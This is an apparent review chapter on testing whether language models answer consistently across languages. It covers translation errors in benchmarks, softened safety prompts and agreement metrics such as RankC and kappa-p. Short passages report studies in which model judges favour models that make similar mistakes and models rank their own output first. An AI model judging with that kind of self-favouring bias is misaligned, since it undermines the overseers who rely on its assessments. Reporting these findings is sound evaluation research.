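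OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came closest to the professionals, with an F1 of 0.55, and found 44 per cent of their spans. xCOMET-XXL scored 0.28, and the other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

GPT-5.2 did much better, with an F1 of 0.95, when it only had to decide whether an item contained any error. But the professionals marked about six spans per item, so most items contained some error, and a program that flagged every item would also have scored well. The automatic annotators agreed with one another about which items had errors hardly more than they would by chance, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

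### What the errors cost

The next step was to link errors to wrong answers. For 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, Thellmann and colleagues knew whether each of up to eight openly downloadable models had answered correctly, in English and in translation. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors together change the probability of an outcome:

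$$\Pr(\text{correct in translation}) = \sigma\big(\beta_1 M + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 K + C\big)$$

$M$ is 1 if the annotator marked at least one error in the translation, and 0 otherwise. $S$ is 1 if the English original is faulty. $K$ is 1 if the model answered the English original correctly. $C$ adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

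Each control rules out a different explanation. Hard questions might contain more translation errors because they are long or technical. $K$ removes much of this effect, since a model often fails a hard question in English too. $S$ accounts for errors that were already in the source text. For example, one English science question says "terrestrial plants" where it must mean "terrestrial planets". The German version repeats the mistake, so someone who read only the German might blame the translator.

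With these controls, a translation with at least one marked error was associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the probability of a correct answer, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among items that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. With xCOMET-XXL's annotations, the drop over all items was smaller, at 4.6 points, and its margin of error just reached zero. Faults in the English original were associated with a drop of about 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Leaving these faults out of the calculation hardly changed the estimate for translation errors, so inherited faults do not explain it.

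Marked errors have a modest effect per item because many are harmless, but they are common. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63 per cent of the translations, weighted by the number of models tested on them, which implies an overall loss of about $0.63 \times 6.8 \approx 4.3$ points. On these items the models were right about 73 per cent of the time in English and 59 per cent in translation. If the estimate is correct, translation errors explain roughly 4 points of this 14-point gap, and the models or the languages account for most of the rest.

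The evidence is correlational, as Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge. A passage that is hard for DeepL to translate into Estonian may also cover a subject that is hard for a model in Estonian, even in a perfect translation, and success in English does not control for that. The annotators' poor agreement is another weakness, though random mistakes in $M$ would more likely hide an effect than create one.

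Thellmann and colleagues also used the regression to predict how each model would have scored if none of the translations had contained an error. Most scores rose by 1 to 4.6 points, and the order of the models barely changed. They conclude that translation errors lower the models' scores roughly equally. However, the method made that result likely because it estimates a single effect of translation errors for all the models. It would not detect that one model was unusually good at guessing the meaning of a garbled question. The true order may well be stable, but showing this would take a regression that allows the effect to differ between models.

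### Correcting the questions and asking again

A more direct method is to repair the translations and see whether the wrong answers go away. In *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Plaza, Melero and colleagues did this with 1,194 MMLU questions and GPT-4, then one of the best models available. They translated the questions into Spanish twice, once with Microsoft's Azure Translator and once with ChatGPT. GPT-4 failed 69 questions in the Azure version that it had answered correctly in English. Two experts found faults in 59 of those 69 translations. One translation gave the painter John Constable as "Juan Alguacil", translating his surname as if it were a job.

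After the experts' corrections, GPT-4 got 34 of the 69 right. With the ChatGPT translations it had failed 57 such questions, and it got about a quarter of them right after correction. Many of the faults that the experts found therefore had not caused the failure, or at least not alone. Even that quarter may overstate the effect of correction, because the study selected questions that GPT-4 had just got wrong, and a model that samples its answers will get some of those right on a second attempt with the same wording. Asking the unchanged questions again as well would have shown how many.

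Human translators make such mistakes too. MGSM is a set of 250 arithmetic problems from GSM8K that professional translators put into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved 97.6 per cent of the problems in English, 95.2 per cent in Swahili and 80.0 per cent in French. Other models also did poorly in French. Since French is a high-resource language, these low scores suggested that something was wrong with the test.

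Both the scoring program and the questions contained errors. The program assumed English number formats, so it read "2.000", a way of writing two thousand in French, as 2. Correcting this raised GPT-5's score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. Together, the corrections reduced the gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions in 250.

The 10 points are hard to dispute, since the model's answers were the same before and after. The other 8.4 depend on how Peter and colleagues chose what to correct. They took translated questions that most strong models failed, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and checked whether models could now solve them. If models still failed, they repeated the process or reworded an ambiguous English original. Rewriting questions until models can solve them will tend to close a gap whether or not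 the first translation was at fault. Many of the original errors were real, though. In German, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", and a question about how many girls were not in the scouts was missing the "not".

### Errors that make questions easier

Translation can also raise scores. Translated text, which linguists call translationese, differs from text originally written in the language. According to *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019), translations tend to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit, and to keep some features of the source language. Earlier work had found that translation systems scored better on passages that were already translations. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites evidence that language models also tend to score better on translated tests than on native ones.

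It is less clear why. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) also found at first that its models predicted translated sentences more easily, but most of their training text was translated. With equal amounts of translated and native training text in a language, the difference practically disappeared. Translated text may therefore be easier for a model only because it is more familiar. Either way, a tester will see much the same effect unless the model's training text has a balance of the two.

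Translation can also reveal the answer through grammar. Suppose a question asks what was too tall in "the vase did not fit on the shelf because it was too tall". In Spanish, "tall" needs a gendered ending, and the correct *alto* agrees with *jarrón* (vase) but not with *estantería* (shelf). Anyone who knows Spanish grammar can therefore answer without the reasoning that the English question tests. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) warn in *Recovered in Translation* that such endings can reveal the right option or point to a wrong one. They add that in many benchmarks the questions and answer options were translated separately, which leads to mismatches in grammar and meaning.

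These effects can make a model look more consistent than its users will find it. A translated question that keeps English word order and idioms may get the same answer as the English original, while a native speaker's phrasing might not. A high consistency score on translated questions partly reflects wording that few people would use.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that a tester has 1,000 translation pairs and that 8 per cent of them, or 80, are mistranslated. The model's answers differ on 60 per cent of the mistranslated pairs and on 15 per cent of the sound ones. (The numbers are invented.)

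| Pairs | Number | Answers differ | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 920 | 138 | 15% |
| Mistranslated | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6% |
| All, after filtering | 944 | about 152 | 16.1% |

The tester sees only the overall disagreement rate of 18.6 per cent. About a quarter of the disagreements (48 of 186) come from the 80 mistranslated pairs. At the normal rate of 15 per cent, 12 of those pairs would have produced different answers even if well translated, so the translation errors add 36 disagreements, or 3.6 percentage points.

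The last row shows the effect of a filter that removes 70 per cent of the mistranslated pairs and no sound ones. This leaves 24 mistranslated pairs, of which about 14 produce different answers. The measured rate falls to 16.1 per cent, so a fairly good filter removes most of the distortion.

Real filters also reject some sound pairs, and the effect on the measured rate depends on which ones. Suppose the filter also rejects 92 of the 920 sound pairs. If it rejects them at random, the measured rate hardly changes. But a filter that penalizes unusual words will tend to reject questions that are hard for the model. In the extreme case, where the model's answers differed on all 92, the measured rate would drop to about 7 per cent, less than half the true rate.

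Translation errors can distort comparisons between languages more than the overall figure. If a model's answers disagree 15 per cent of the time when the translation is correct and 60 per cent when it is wrong, translation error rates of 2 per cent for Spanish and 20 per cent for Telugu will produce 15.9 per cent disagreement in Spanish and 24 per cent in Telugu. The model would look markedly less consistent in Telugu, the lower-resource language, although only the translations differ.

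### Checking and repairing translations

Back-translation takes little effort, and survey researchers have long used it. It would expose many of the errors in MGSM, such as a German problem in which "Tuesday" had become *Donnerstag*, which translates back as "Thursday". It would not reliably expose the error in the French moral question, because *Faux* can correctly be translated back as "Wrong". Plaza and colleagues suggest a variant in which the model also answers the back-translated English question. If its answer differs from its answer to the original, the translation is probably at fault. This variant ignores harmless changes in wording, but it misses errors that the back-translation corrects and wrongly flags translations when the back-translation introduces an error.

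Back-translation is more likely to undo an error when the same system translates in both directions. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) had language models translate sentences from Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, into other languages and back. A program then estimated how close each result was in meaning to the original Singlish. The best model's Tamil translations scored about 30 out of 100, and the versions translated back from Tamil scored about 81. Expert-verified Tamil translations also scored only about 31, so the program could barely recognise good Tamil. The 81 is more encouraging, but a model that misuses a Tamil word may translate that word back to the original meaning.

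Testers can also have a program or a language model score every translation, then drop those below some threshold. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that language models are poor at this. When asked to score several candidate translations from 1 to 10, they gave higher scores to those that came first, even when they had identified obvious errors in them. Ranking the candidates several times, with each candidate appearing in every position, works better, but it can only pick the best of the available candidates. An overall score also tends to hide the errors that matter most here. One wrong weekday in a hundred-word problem makes little difference to the translation's general quality but may change the answer.

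Automatic judges can also penalise faithful translations. In the study by Thellmann and colleagues, 14 per cent of the spans that Mistral-Large marked as translation errors overlapped with places where the English itself was odd, compared with 8 per cent of the spans marked by the professionals. A filter built on such a judge would reject some accurate translations of badly written questions.

Some testers instead check whether strong models can solve the translated question. This misses errors that a model can correct for. Most models solved the problem with the wrong weekday by inferring its intended meaning. Peter and colleagues found the mistake only by reading the question themselves.

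Human post-editing, in which people correct a machine translation, is probably the best of these checks, but testers often lack the resources for it. According to Yukhymenko and colleagues, people corrected only about 20 per cent of the machine translations in Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. More than 60 volunteers checking Spanish benchmarks covered a third of the items in two months. Editors also miss errors, as the professional translations in MGSM show. And some questions can't be translated. One MMLU question asks what people meant by the "American multiplication table", an old phrase for the rapid growth of the US population. A literal Spanish translation means nothing to most readers, and an explanation would give away the answer.

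A more radical remedy is to stop translating and have writers in each language compose their own questions from a shared plan, such as "ask for the year in which this treaty was signed". The wording would be free of translationese. But somebody would still have to check that the Spanish and Korean writers had asked for the same thing, which takes the same judgement as checking a translation. The plan would also have to specify what the answer depends on, which is easy for treaty dates and much harder for open questions.

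Without a shared plan, the questions do not form pairs, and the tester can compare only average scores. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models on translated MMLU and on tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The two kinds of test ranked the models similarly when the native test covered standard school and university subjects. The rankings agreed much less when it covered Swedish people and events, although that test also differed in requiring free-form answers. Native tests are valuable, but their content differs as well as their language, so a drop in score on them does not show that a model answered the same question in two ways.

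### Translating the answers, and letting the tested model translate

Many testers translate the model's answers into English before comparing them. This can introduce new errors that hide a real disagreement or create a false one. If a model calls the same man a woman's *jiùjiu* (mother's brother) in one conversation and her *shūshu* (father's younger brother) in another, both answers become "uncle" in English and appear to agree. A careless translation can also make matching answers look different, as when the Spanish *un billón* (a trillion) becomes "a billion". A tester can catch some of these errors by having a bilingual person compare a sample of the original answers.

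When the model under test also translates the questions, its mistakes can cancel out, even if it is the best translator available for the language. If a model wrongly treats a certain Tamil word as meaning "nephew", it will use that word when it translates a question about a nephew, interpret it as "nephew" when it answers, and appear consistent. A Tamil speaker who asks about a nephew in ordinary Tamil will get a different answer.

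Some indirect evidence suggests that models do better on text they wrote themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts in low-resource languages, translate them into English and score the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average. Part of this advantage came from each model's bias towards its own work when scoring, but some seemed to come from the texts, which were repetitive in ways that suited the model that wrote them. The effect was strongest in the languages the models handled least well. However, the models invented these texts, and a model translating a fixed question has less freedom to produce text that suits it.

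The Spanish study comes closest to directly testing whether a model does better on its own translations. GPT-4 failed fewer questions in ChatGPT's translation than in Azure's, and Plaza and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may understand its own translations better. But the experts found far fewer faults in the ChatGPT versions, 25 compared with 59, which alone could explain the difference. Testers can largely avoid the problem by using a different model to translate, or by repeating the test with a second translator and checking that the results hold.

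### Softened requests in safety tests

Translation errors can distort safety tests by making a harmful request harmless. A tester usually starts with English requests that a model ought to refuse, translates them and counts the refusals in each language. One such request might be "How do I sell a hot car?", where "hot" means stolen. If the translator takes the word literally, the question becomes one about a car that overheats, and a model does nothing wrong by answering it. A tester who counts refusals will still record a failure, making the model seem less safe in that language, while one who judges how harmful the reply is will record a success, even though the model never received the harmful request. The same error can therefore widen or narrow the apparent gap between languages, depending on how the tester scores the replies.

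Machine translation tends to soften the original text. Chua and colleagues report that most standard translation models either sanitise toxic text, because of built-in safety filters, or mistranslate regional slang. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes the same problem. *CREST* (2025) used language models to translate English safety data into many languages and told the models to preserve the tone of each sentence, but concedes that lost cultural cues may still change how toxic the result seems.

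Translation can also introduce offensive language that the original lacked, which *No Language Left Behind* (2022) calls "added toxicity". The translation system may have chosen a word badly or added one with no basis in the original. A model that refuses the translated prompt may then look overcautious, even though its refusal was a sensible response to the text it received.

Chua and colleagues took unusual care over translation when they built RabakBench, a set of 1,341 Singlish texts with Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions, about three-quarters of them unsafe. For each language, professional linguists produced 20 reference translations in three rounds. They chose among machine translations or wrote their own, then shortlisted the versions that best kept both the meaning and the harmfulness, and finally agreed on one per text. A language model then translated the full set, with the most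 relevant references included in its prompt. A second group of experts rated a sample from 1 to 5, and the model's Chinese and Malay translations scored within 0.2 points of the verified human ones.

The check matters because RabakBench copies its safety labels from the Singlish to the translations. A text that was hate speech in Singlish keeps that label in Tamil even if the Tamil is merely rude, and a safety filter that lets it through is marked wrong. Since the experts rated only a sample, some mislabeled translations probably remain.

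Having language models check the translations costs less. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), two models judged whether each translated request kept the action, its target, any constraints and the practical content. They passed between 86.5 and 100 per cent of the requests. At the low end, more than one request in eight failed, a higher error rate than in the invented example above. The judges and the translators all came from OpenAI, so the judges may miss errors that the translators make. The study therefore added a Google model as a third judge for the lower-resource languages and repeated tests with a different translator.

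Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the harms included in the English version. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls for tests that go beyond translated English prompts and reflect the cultures in which people use the models. RabakBench partly does this, since many of its texts began as comments on Singaporean web forums, but its Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions are still translations.

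## How agreement between answers is measured

Even with perfect translations of the questions, a tester has to decide whether each pair of answers matches and then combine thousands of these verdicts into a score. Choices at both steps can greatly change the result.

### When two short answers match

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to decide whether two answers match. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, put questions from Global-MMLU to eight models in 20 languages. If the options come in the same order in every language, two answers match when the model picks the same letter. But a model that guesses at random among four options will match itself a quarter of the time, and one that tends to pick the first option when unsure will match itself more often, whatever the question. People also rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from.

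Free-form answers need a rule that works across spellings and scripts, so that "Argentina" matches "阿根廷". Xing, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, took the correct answers for their test from Wikidata, a free database that lists the names of each person, place or thing in many languages. A tester can also use such lists to match answers, by checking whether both lead to the same entry. But the lists have gaps. The Russian name Чайковский appears in Latin letters as Tchaikovsky, Tschaikowski and Chaikovski, and a list may lack the spelling the model used. Different answers can also be matched by mistake, since "Georgia" is both a country and an American state.

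Xing and colleagues instead used LaBSE, a program that turns a text in any of many languages into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They scored agreement by how closely the embeddings of two answers lined up, with 1 meaning that they point in exactly the same direction. Correct answers compared across 12 languages averaged only 0.849, so the 0.706 scored by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 looks better against that ceiling than against 1. The ceiling also varied by subject, from 0.817 for history to 0.870 for films. Such a score is more useful for ranking models than for deciding whether two particular answers agree, because different answers, such as two neighbouring years, may well get similar numbers.

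Many testers now use a language model to judge whether two answers agree. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, gave the model the question and both answers, named the two languages, and asked whether the answers conveyed the same core fact. A good model will treat "PSG" and "Paris Saint-Germain" as the same football club, even if no list of names includes the abbreviation.

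Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model, from Meta, as 67 per cent correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51 per cent. Deciding whether two answers are the same is a different and probably easier task, but it is still prudent to choose a judge from a different family than the model under test.

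A judge's verdicts may also fail to be transitive. A model might give someone's birthplace as "London" in one language, "England" in another and "Manchester" in a third. A lenient judge could match London with England and England with Manchester, but no sensible judge would match London with Manchester. Looking up each answer in a database avoids this problem because every answer is assigned to one class before any answers are compared. However, "London" and "England" then count as a plain disagreement.

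### Long answers

None of these rules works well for an answer several paragraphs long. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, propose a method that they call "translate then evaluate". It has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question in English and in another language.
2. Translate the second answer into English.
3. Have a program break one of the two answers into separate claims and check whether the other answer supports each claim.
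4. Swap the two answers and repeat the third step.

The share of the translated answer's claims that the English answer supports is the precision. The share of the English answer's claims that the translated answer supports is the recall. Both are necessary because a short, vague answer can have high precision while leaving out nearly everything. When Gupta and colleagues asked a small Llama model about Mendel's laws of inheritance, it described three laws in English, in 365 words. The Hindi answer came to 85 words in translation, left out much of this and contradicted some of the rest. Suppose that such an answer makes 4 claims, 3 of which the English supports, and that it supports only 3 of the 15 claims in the English answer. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.20. The harmonic mean combines the two figures and stays close to the lower one:

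$$F = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.20}{0.75 + 0.20} \approx 0.32$$

Gupta and colleagues average precision and recall over all the questions in a test, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages as the model's consistency in that language.

The method needs no answer key and works for any language with a good translator into English. However, it treats an omission the same as a contradiction. Two accurate accounts of the causes of a war could score poorly against each other because they stress different causes. The English answer is also the standard, so a fuller answer in Hindi loses marks for its extra facts.

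Gupta and colleagues checked how much noise the method adds by translating English answers into ten languages and back, then comparing the results with the originals. A perfect method would have scored 1, but the scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. A real test involves only one translation, so it may lose less, but they used the same system in both directions, which can hide errors. Native speakers gave the one-way translations an average of 4.26 out of 5 for keeping the information in the originals. It seems reasonable to treat a score of about 0.9 as close to perfect agreement.

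They also compared replies to people in distress, using a different kind of rule. Three programs checked whether each reply expressed an emotion such as warmth, acknowledged the person's situation, and asked about their feelings. Two replies matched if they got the same three verdicts. This rule is an equivalence relation because each reply gets its verdicts separately. The same design suits refusals, but its errors accumulate. The three programs were right 87, 87 and 96 per cent of the time on Reddit posts. If their errors were independent, two replies that deserved the same verdicts would match only about 56 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's replies matched 82 per cent of the time, so the errors must tend to coincide, or the programs must be more accurate on a chatbot's prose than on Reddit posts.

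### Overlap of correct answers

Once each pair has a verdict, the simplest score is the share of pairs that match. An older measure, which Qi and colleagues take from a 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues, looks only at correct answers:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of questions answered correctly in both languages}}{\text{number answered correctly in at least one}}$$

If a model answers 40 questions correctly in both languages and 20 in only one, the overlap is 40/60, or 67 per cent. Questions it gets wrong in both languages don't count, so the overlap measures shared knowledge more than consistency. It also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right on 80 per cent of questions in English and 40 per cent in Greek cannot score above 40/80, or 50 per cent, even if it also gets right in English every question it gets right in Greek.

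### RankC

Qi and colleagues designed RankC to give credit for shared errors and near misses. Each question comes with a fixed list of candidate answers, translated into every language. For "Steve Jobs worked for ...", the ten candidates include Apple, Nintendo, the BBC and Berlin. To compare two languages, the tester ranks the candidates in each by the probability the model gives them, then compares the two rankings.

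Let $P@j$ be the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two rankings have in common, whatever their order. With $N$ candidates, the score for one question is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

RankC is the mean of these scores over all the questions. The weights add up to 1, and each is about 37 per cent of the one before, so the top of the ranking matters most. With three candidates, the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The table compares the ranking ABC in one language with several possible rankings in the other.

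| Ranking in the other language | $P@1$ | $P@2$ | $P@3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| ACB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.878 |
| BAC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.335 |
| CBA | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.213 |

In BAC, the top two candidates are swapped, so the first term is zero and the score is 0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335. In ACB, the second and third are swapped, which only halves the middle term. Qi and colleagues illustrate this case with a question about the original language of the film *The Godfather*. Asked in English, the model ranks Italian first, English second and Russian third. Asked in Spanish, it puts Russian ahead of English. The score is high even though Italian, the top answer in both languages, is wrong.

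RankC scores are easy to misread. Even unrelated rankings score well above zero, because two random sets of $j$ candidates out of $N$ share $j/N$ of their members on average. With three candidates, the expected score for unrelated rankings is

$$0.665 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.245 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.090 \times 1 \approx 0.475$$

With ten candidates, which is close to the average in the tests by Qi and colleagues, unrelated rankings would score about 16 per cent. The average of 25 per cent they report for BLOOM-3b is therefore not far above this.

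Qi and colleagues calculate that a model that ranks ten candidates per question and has the same top answer in both languages every time would score at least 63 per cent, and they call two languages highly consistent from about that level. But 63 per cent is only the weight given to first place. A shared top answer also appears in both languages' top two, top three and so on, which raises the minimum to about 79 per cent. A pair of languages that scores 63 per cent must therefore have different top answers on at least a fifth of the questions, and could have them on more than half.

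The weights are also a choice. Qi and colleagues considered weights that decrease linearly with rank, but preferred steeper ones because they made the most consistent pairs of languages stand out. If the top two of ten candidates swap places, a user would get a different answer, and the score would be 0.37 with the steeper weights and 0.80 with the linear ones.

Qi and colleagues describe RankC as independent of accuracy. Its formula does not use the correct answers, so a model can score well by giving the same wrong answers in both languages. However, ranking the nine models in their results by average accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by average RankC. A model that knows more facts in both languages will put the same correct candidate first more often, which raises RankC even if nothing else about the model has changed.

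### Agreement that comes from accuracy alone

When a model is accurate in two languages, high agreement between its answers is weak evidence that anything links them. If it answers 90 per cent of questions correctly in each language, and whether it gets a question right in one is independent of whether it gets it right in the other, it will still give the same correct answer to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81$ per cent of them. At 50 per cent accuracy, the figure would be 25 per cent.

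Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called $\kappa_p$ (kappa-p), which they devised to compare one model with another. Mishra and colleagues apply it to a single model in two languages. For questions with $K$ options each,

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

$\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the model assigns to the correct option in each language, which roughly equal its accuracies. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that both answers are right plus the chance that both are the same wrong option, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two answers match when the model samples one in each language according to its probabilities.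 A value of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce, and 1 is the maximum.

In an invented test with four options per question, one model is 90 per cent accurate in both languages and its answers match 88 per cent of the time. The expected agreement is 81.3 per cent, so $\kappa_p$ is about 0.36. A second model is 50 per cent accurate in both languages and its answers match 60 per cent of the time. The expected agreement is 33.3 per cent, so $\kappa_p$ is 0.40. The second model's answers match less often, but they are more closely linked across the two languages.

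The correction removes part of the effect of accuracy. Across the eight models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.97 with Cohen's kappa and 0.79 with $\kappa_p$. Cohen's kappa is an older measure that allows for chance agreement but not for accuracy. The remaining correlation may exist because better models really are more consistent, but some of it could come from the questions. Hard questions tend to be hard in every language, so even two unrelated models will be right on many of the same ones, and the formula counts this as agreement beyond chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore also compared different models within one language, and found that a model usually agreed more with itself across languages than with other models.

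A low $\kappa_p$ is harder to interpret, because the measure counts uncertainty as disagreement. Mishra and colleagues give an example with three questions and three options, in which the model's top option for each question is the same in both languages and has a probability of 0.50. The second option has a probability of 0.45 and the third 0.05 in one language, and these are reversed in the other. Cohen's kappa, which uses only the top options, is a perfect 1, while RankC is 0.878 and $\kappa_p$ is −0.128. Mishra and colleagues take the negative value as a sign that $\kappa_p$ has detected a conflict that the other measures miss. It has, but $\kappa_p$ would have been only +0.128 even if the probabilities had been identical in the two languages. A model this uncertain could not have scored much higher, however little its answers depended on language.

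Another limitation is that Mishra and colleagues could use $\kappa_p$ only on multiple-choice questions. They note that no comparable measure exists for free-form answers.

### Testing whether a gain is more than accuracy

Developers who try to make a model more consistent face a related problem. If a new method makes the model more accurate, its answers will agree more often as a side effect. Diskind and colleagues separate the two effects by sorting pairs of answers into three states: both correct, one correct and both wrong. They measure how often answers agree in each state under the old method, then calculate how much agreement the new method would produce if those rates stayed the same and only the sizes of the groups changed:

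$$\text{expected agreement} = \sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree} \mid s)\; P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

An invented example shows the calculation.

| State | Agreement under the old method | Share of pairs under the new method | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.588 |
| One correct | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Both wrong | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Expected agreement | | | about 0.646 |

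If the observed agreement is 69 per cent, accuracy accounts for 64.6 and leaves about 4.4 points unexplained.

The first two rates also help check the judge. If each question has one correct answer, they should be exactly 1 and 0. A first rate of 0.98 suggests that the judge sometimes fails to match two correct answers, and a second rate of 0.05 suggests that it sometimes matches a correct answer with a wrong one, or has misgraded one of them. Real differences in consistency on these questions can come only from the third state, where the model is wrong in both languages and may or may not make the same mistake.

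In Diskind and colleagues' main comparison, a baseline model answered in the language of the question, and its answers agreed 49.8 per cent of the time. When the model instead worked through each question in every test language and chose one final answer from the results, agreement rose to 74.1 per cent. Higher accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1 per cent, leaving a gain of 6.0 points that accuracy does not explain. This remaining gain was statistically significant in two standard tests. But such tests usually treat each pair of answers as independent evidence, and here the same answer can appear in many pairs, one for each other language.

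The cause of the 6 points is less clear. The models usually drew their answers at random, and choosing from many attempts makes an answer steadier, which increases agreement even between two attempts in the same language. Steadiness can't be the whole explanation, because letting the model pick one language to reason in, with a single attempt, also gave an unexplained gain of 4.3 points. The groups may also have changed in makeup as well as size. If the new method corrects the easier mistakes, the pairs left in the "both wrong" group concern harder questions, and there is no reason to expect the old agreement rate to hold for them. Agreement can also rise because a model gives the same stock reply whenever it is unsure, which is a problem for attempts to train models to agree.

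### How much disagreement is chance

As in the earlier example of Popov and Marconi, two sampled answers can differ even if language plays no part. If a model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, in English and in Korean alike, one answer from each language will disagree with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

This is the noise floor, the amount of disagreement that sampling alone would produce.

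The remedy is to ask each question twice in the same language as a control. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ in the first language and $q_i$ its probability in the second. Two independent answers from different languages disagree with probability $D_{pq} = 1 - \sum_i p_i q_i$. Two answers from the first language disagree with probability $D_{pp} = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, and two from the second with probability $D_{qq} = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$. Subtracting the average of the two controls leaves

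$$D_{pq} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{pp} + D_{qq}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero when the probabilities are the same in both languages and positive otherwise, so the excess over the controls reflects only the effect of language. The table applies the formula to three invented models.

| A and B in English | A and B in Korean | English against Korean | English repeated | Korean repeated | Excess |
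|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 42% | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 54% | 42% | 48% | 9 points |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 42% | 9 points |

The model in the last row gives different answers across languages less often than the model in the first row, but only the last model's behavior depends on the language. The last row also shows why the control has to cover both languages. A tester who repeated only the English questions would find no noise and attribute all 30 points to language, while one who repeated only the Korean questions would get a negative excess.

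Sampling noise can account for much of the measured difference between languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) averaged the embeddings of up to ten responses to each question and compared the averages across languages. The distance between languages shrank as the number of responses rose, and the study concludes that cross-lingual gaps are largely due to variation between responses. Averaging ten independent responses reduces the random part of the squared distance to a tenth, but it does not remove a real difference between the languages.

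However, users normally see only one answer. If a model's answers are consistent in English but vary in Korean, as in the last row of the table, Korean speakers get a worse service, even if their answers would be right on average. The repeats are therefore worth reporting separately, as well as using to calculate the excess.

Taking only the model's most probable answer removes nearly all the sampling noise, but it can exaggerate small differences in probability and hide large ones. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that split their probability between two options as 0.49 to 0.51 and as 0.51 to 0.49. Their top answers differ, though their probabilities are almost identical. Splits of 0.99 to 0.01 and 0.51 to 0.49 give the same top answer despite very different levels of confidence. Both problems can also arise when comparing one model's answers in two languages.

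A further control is to reword the question in the same language, because translation changes the wording as well as the language, and a model may be sensitive to wording in general. Xing and colleagues tried three versions of their questions and found that each model's average consistency hardly changed. But an average can stay the same while the answers to particular questions change, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of wording on individual pairs. Ruling that out would require comparing the answers to each English question's paraphrases with the answers to its translations.

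### What a finite test can claim

No finite test can show that a model will never violate the cross-lingual requirement, but it can put a limit on how often violations occur. Suppose that a tester draws 300 translation pairs at random and independently, and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were $v$, the chance of this result would be $(1-v)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

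$$(1-v)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a tester checks 300 pairs and finds no violations, the violation rate is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the limit when there are no violations is 3 divided by the number of pairs, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 pairs. If the tester had found 3 violations in the 300 pairs, the observed rate would be 1 per cent and the limit about 2.6 per cent.

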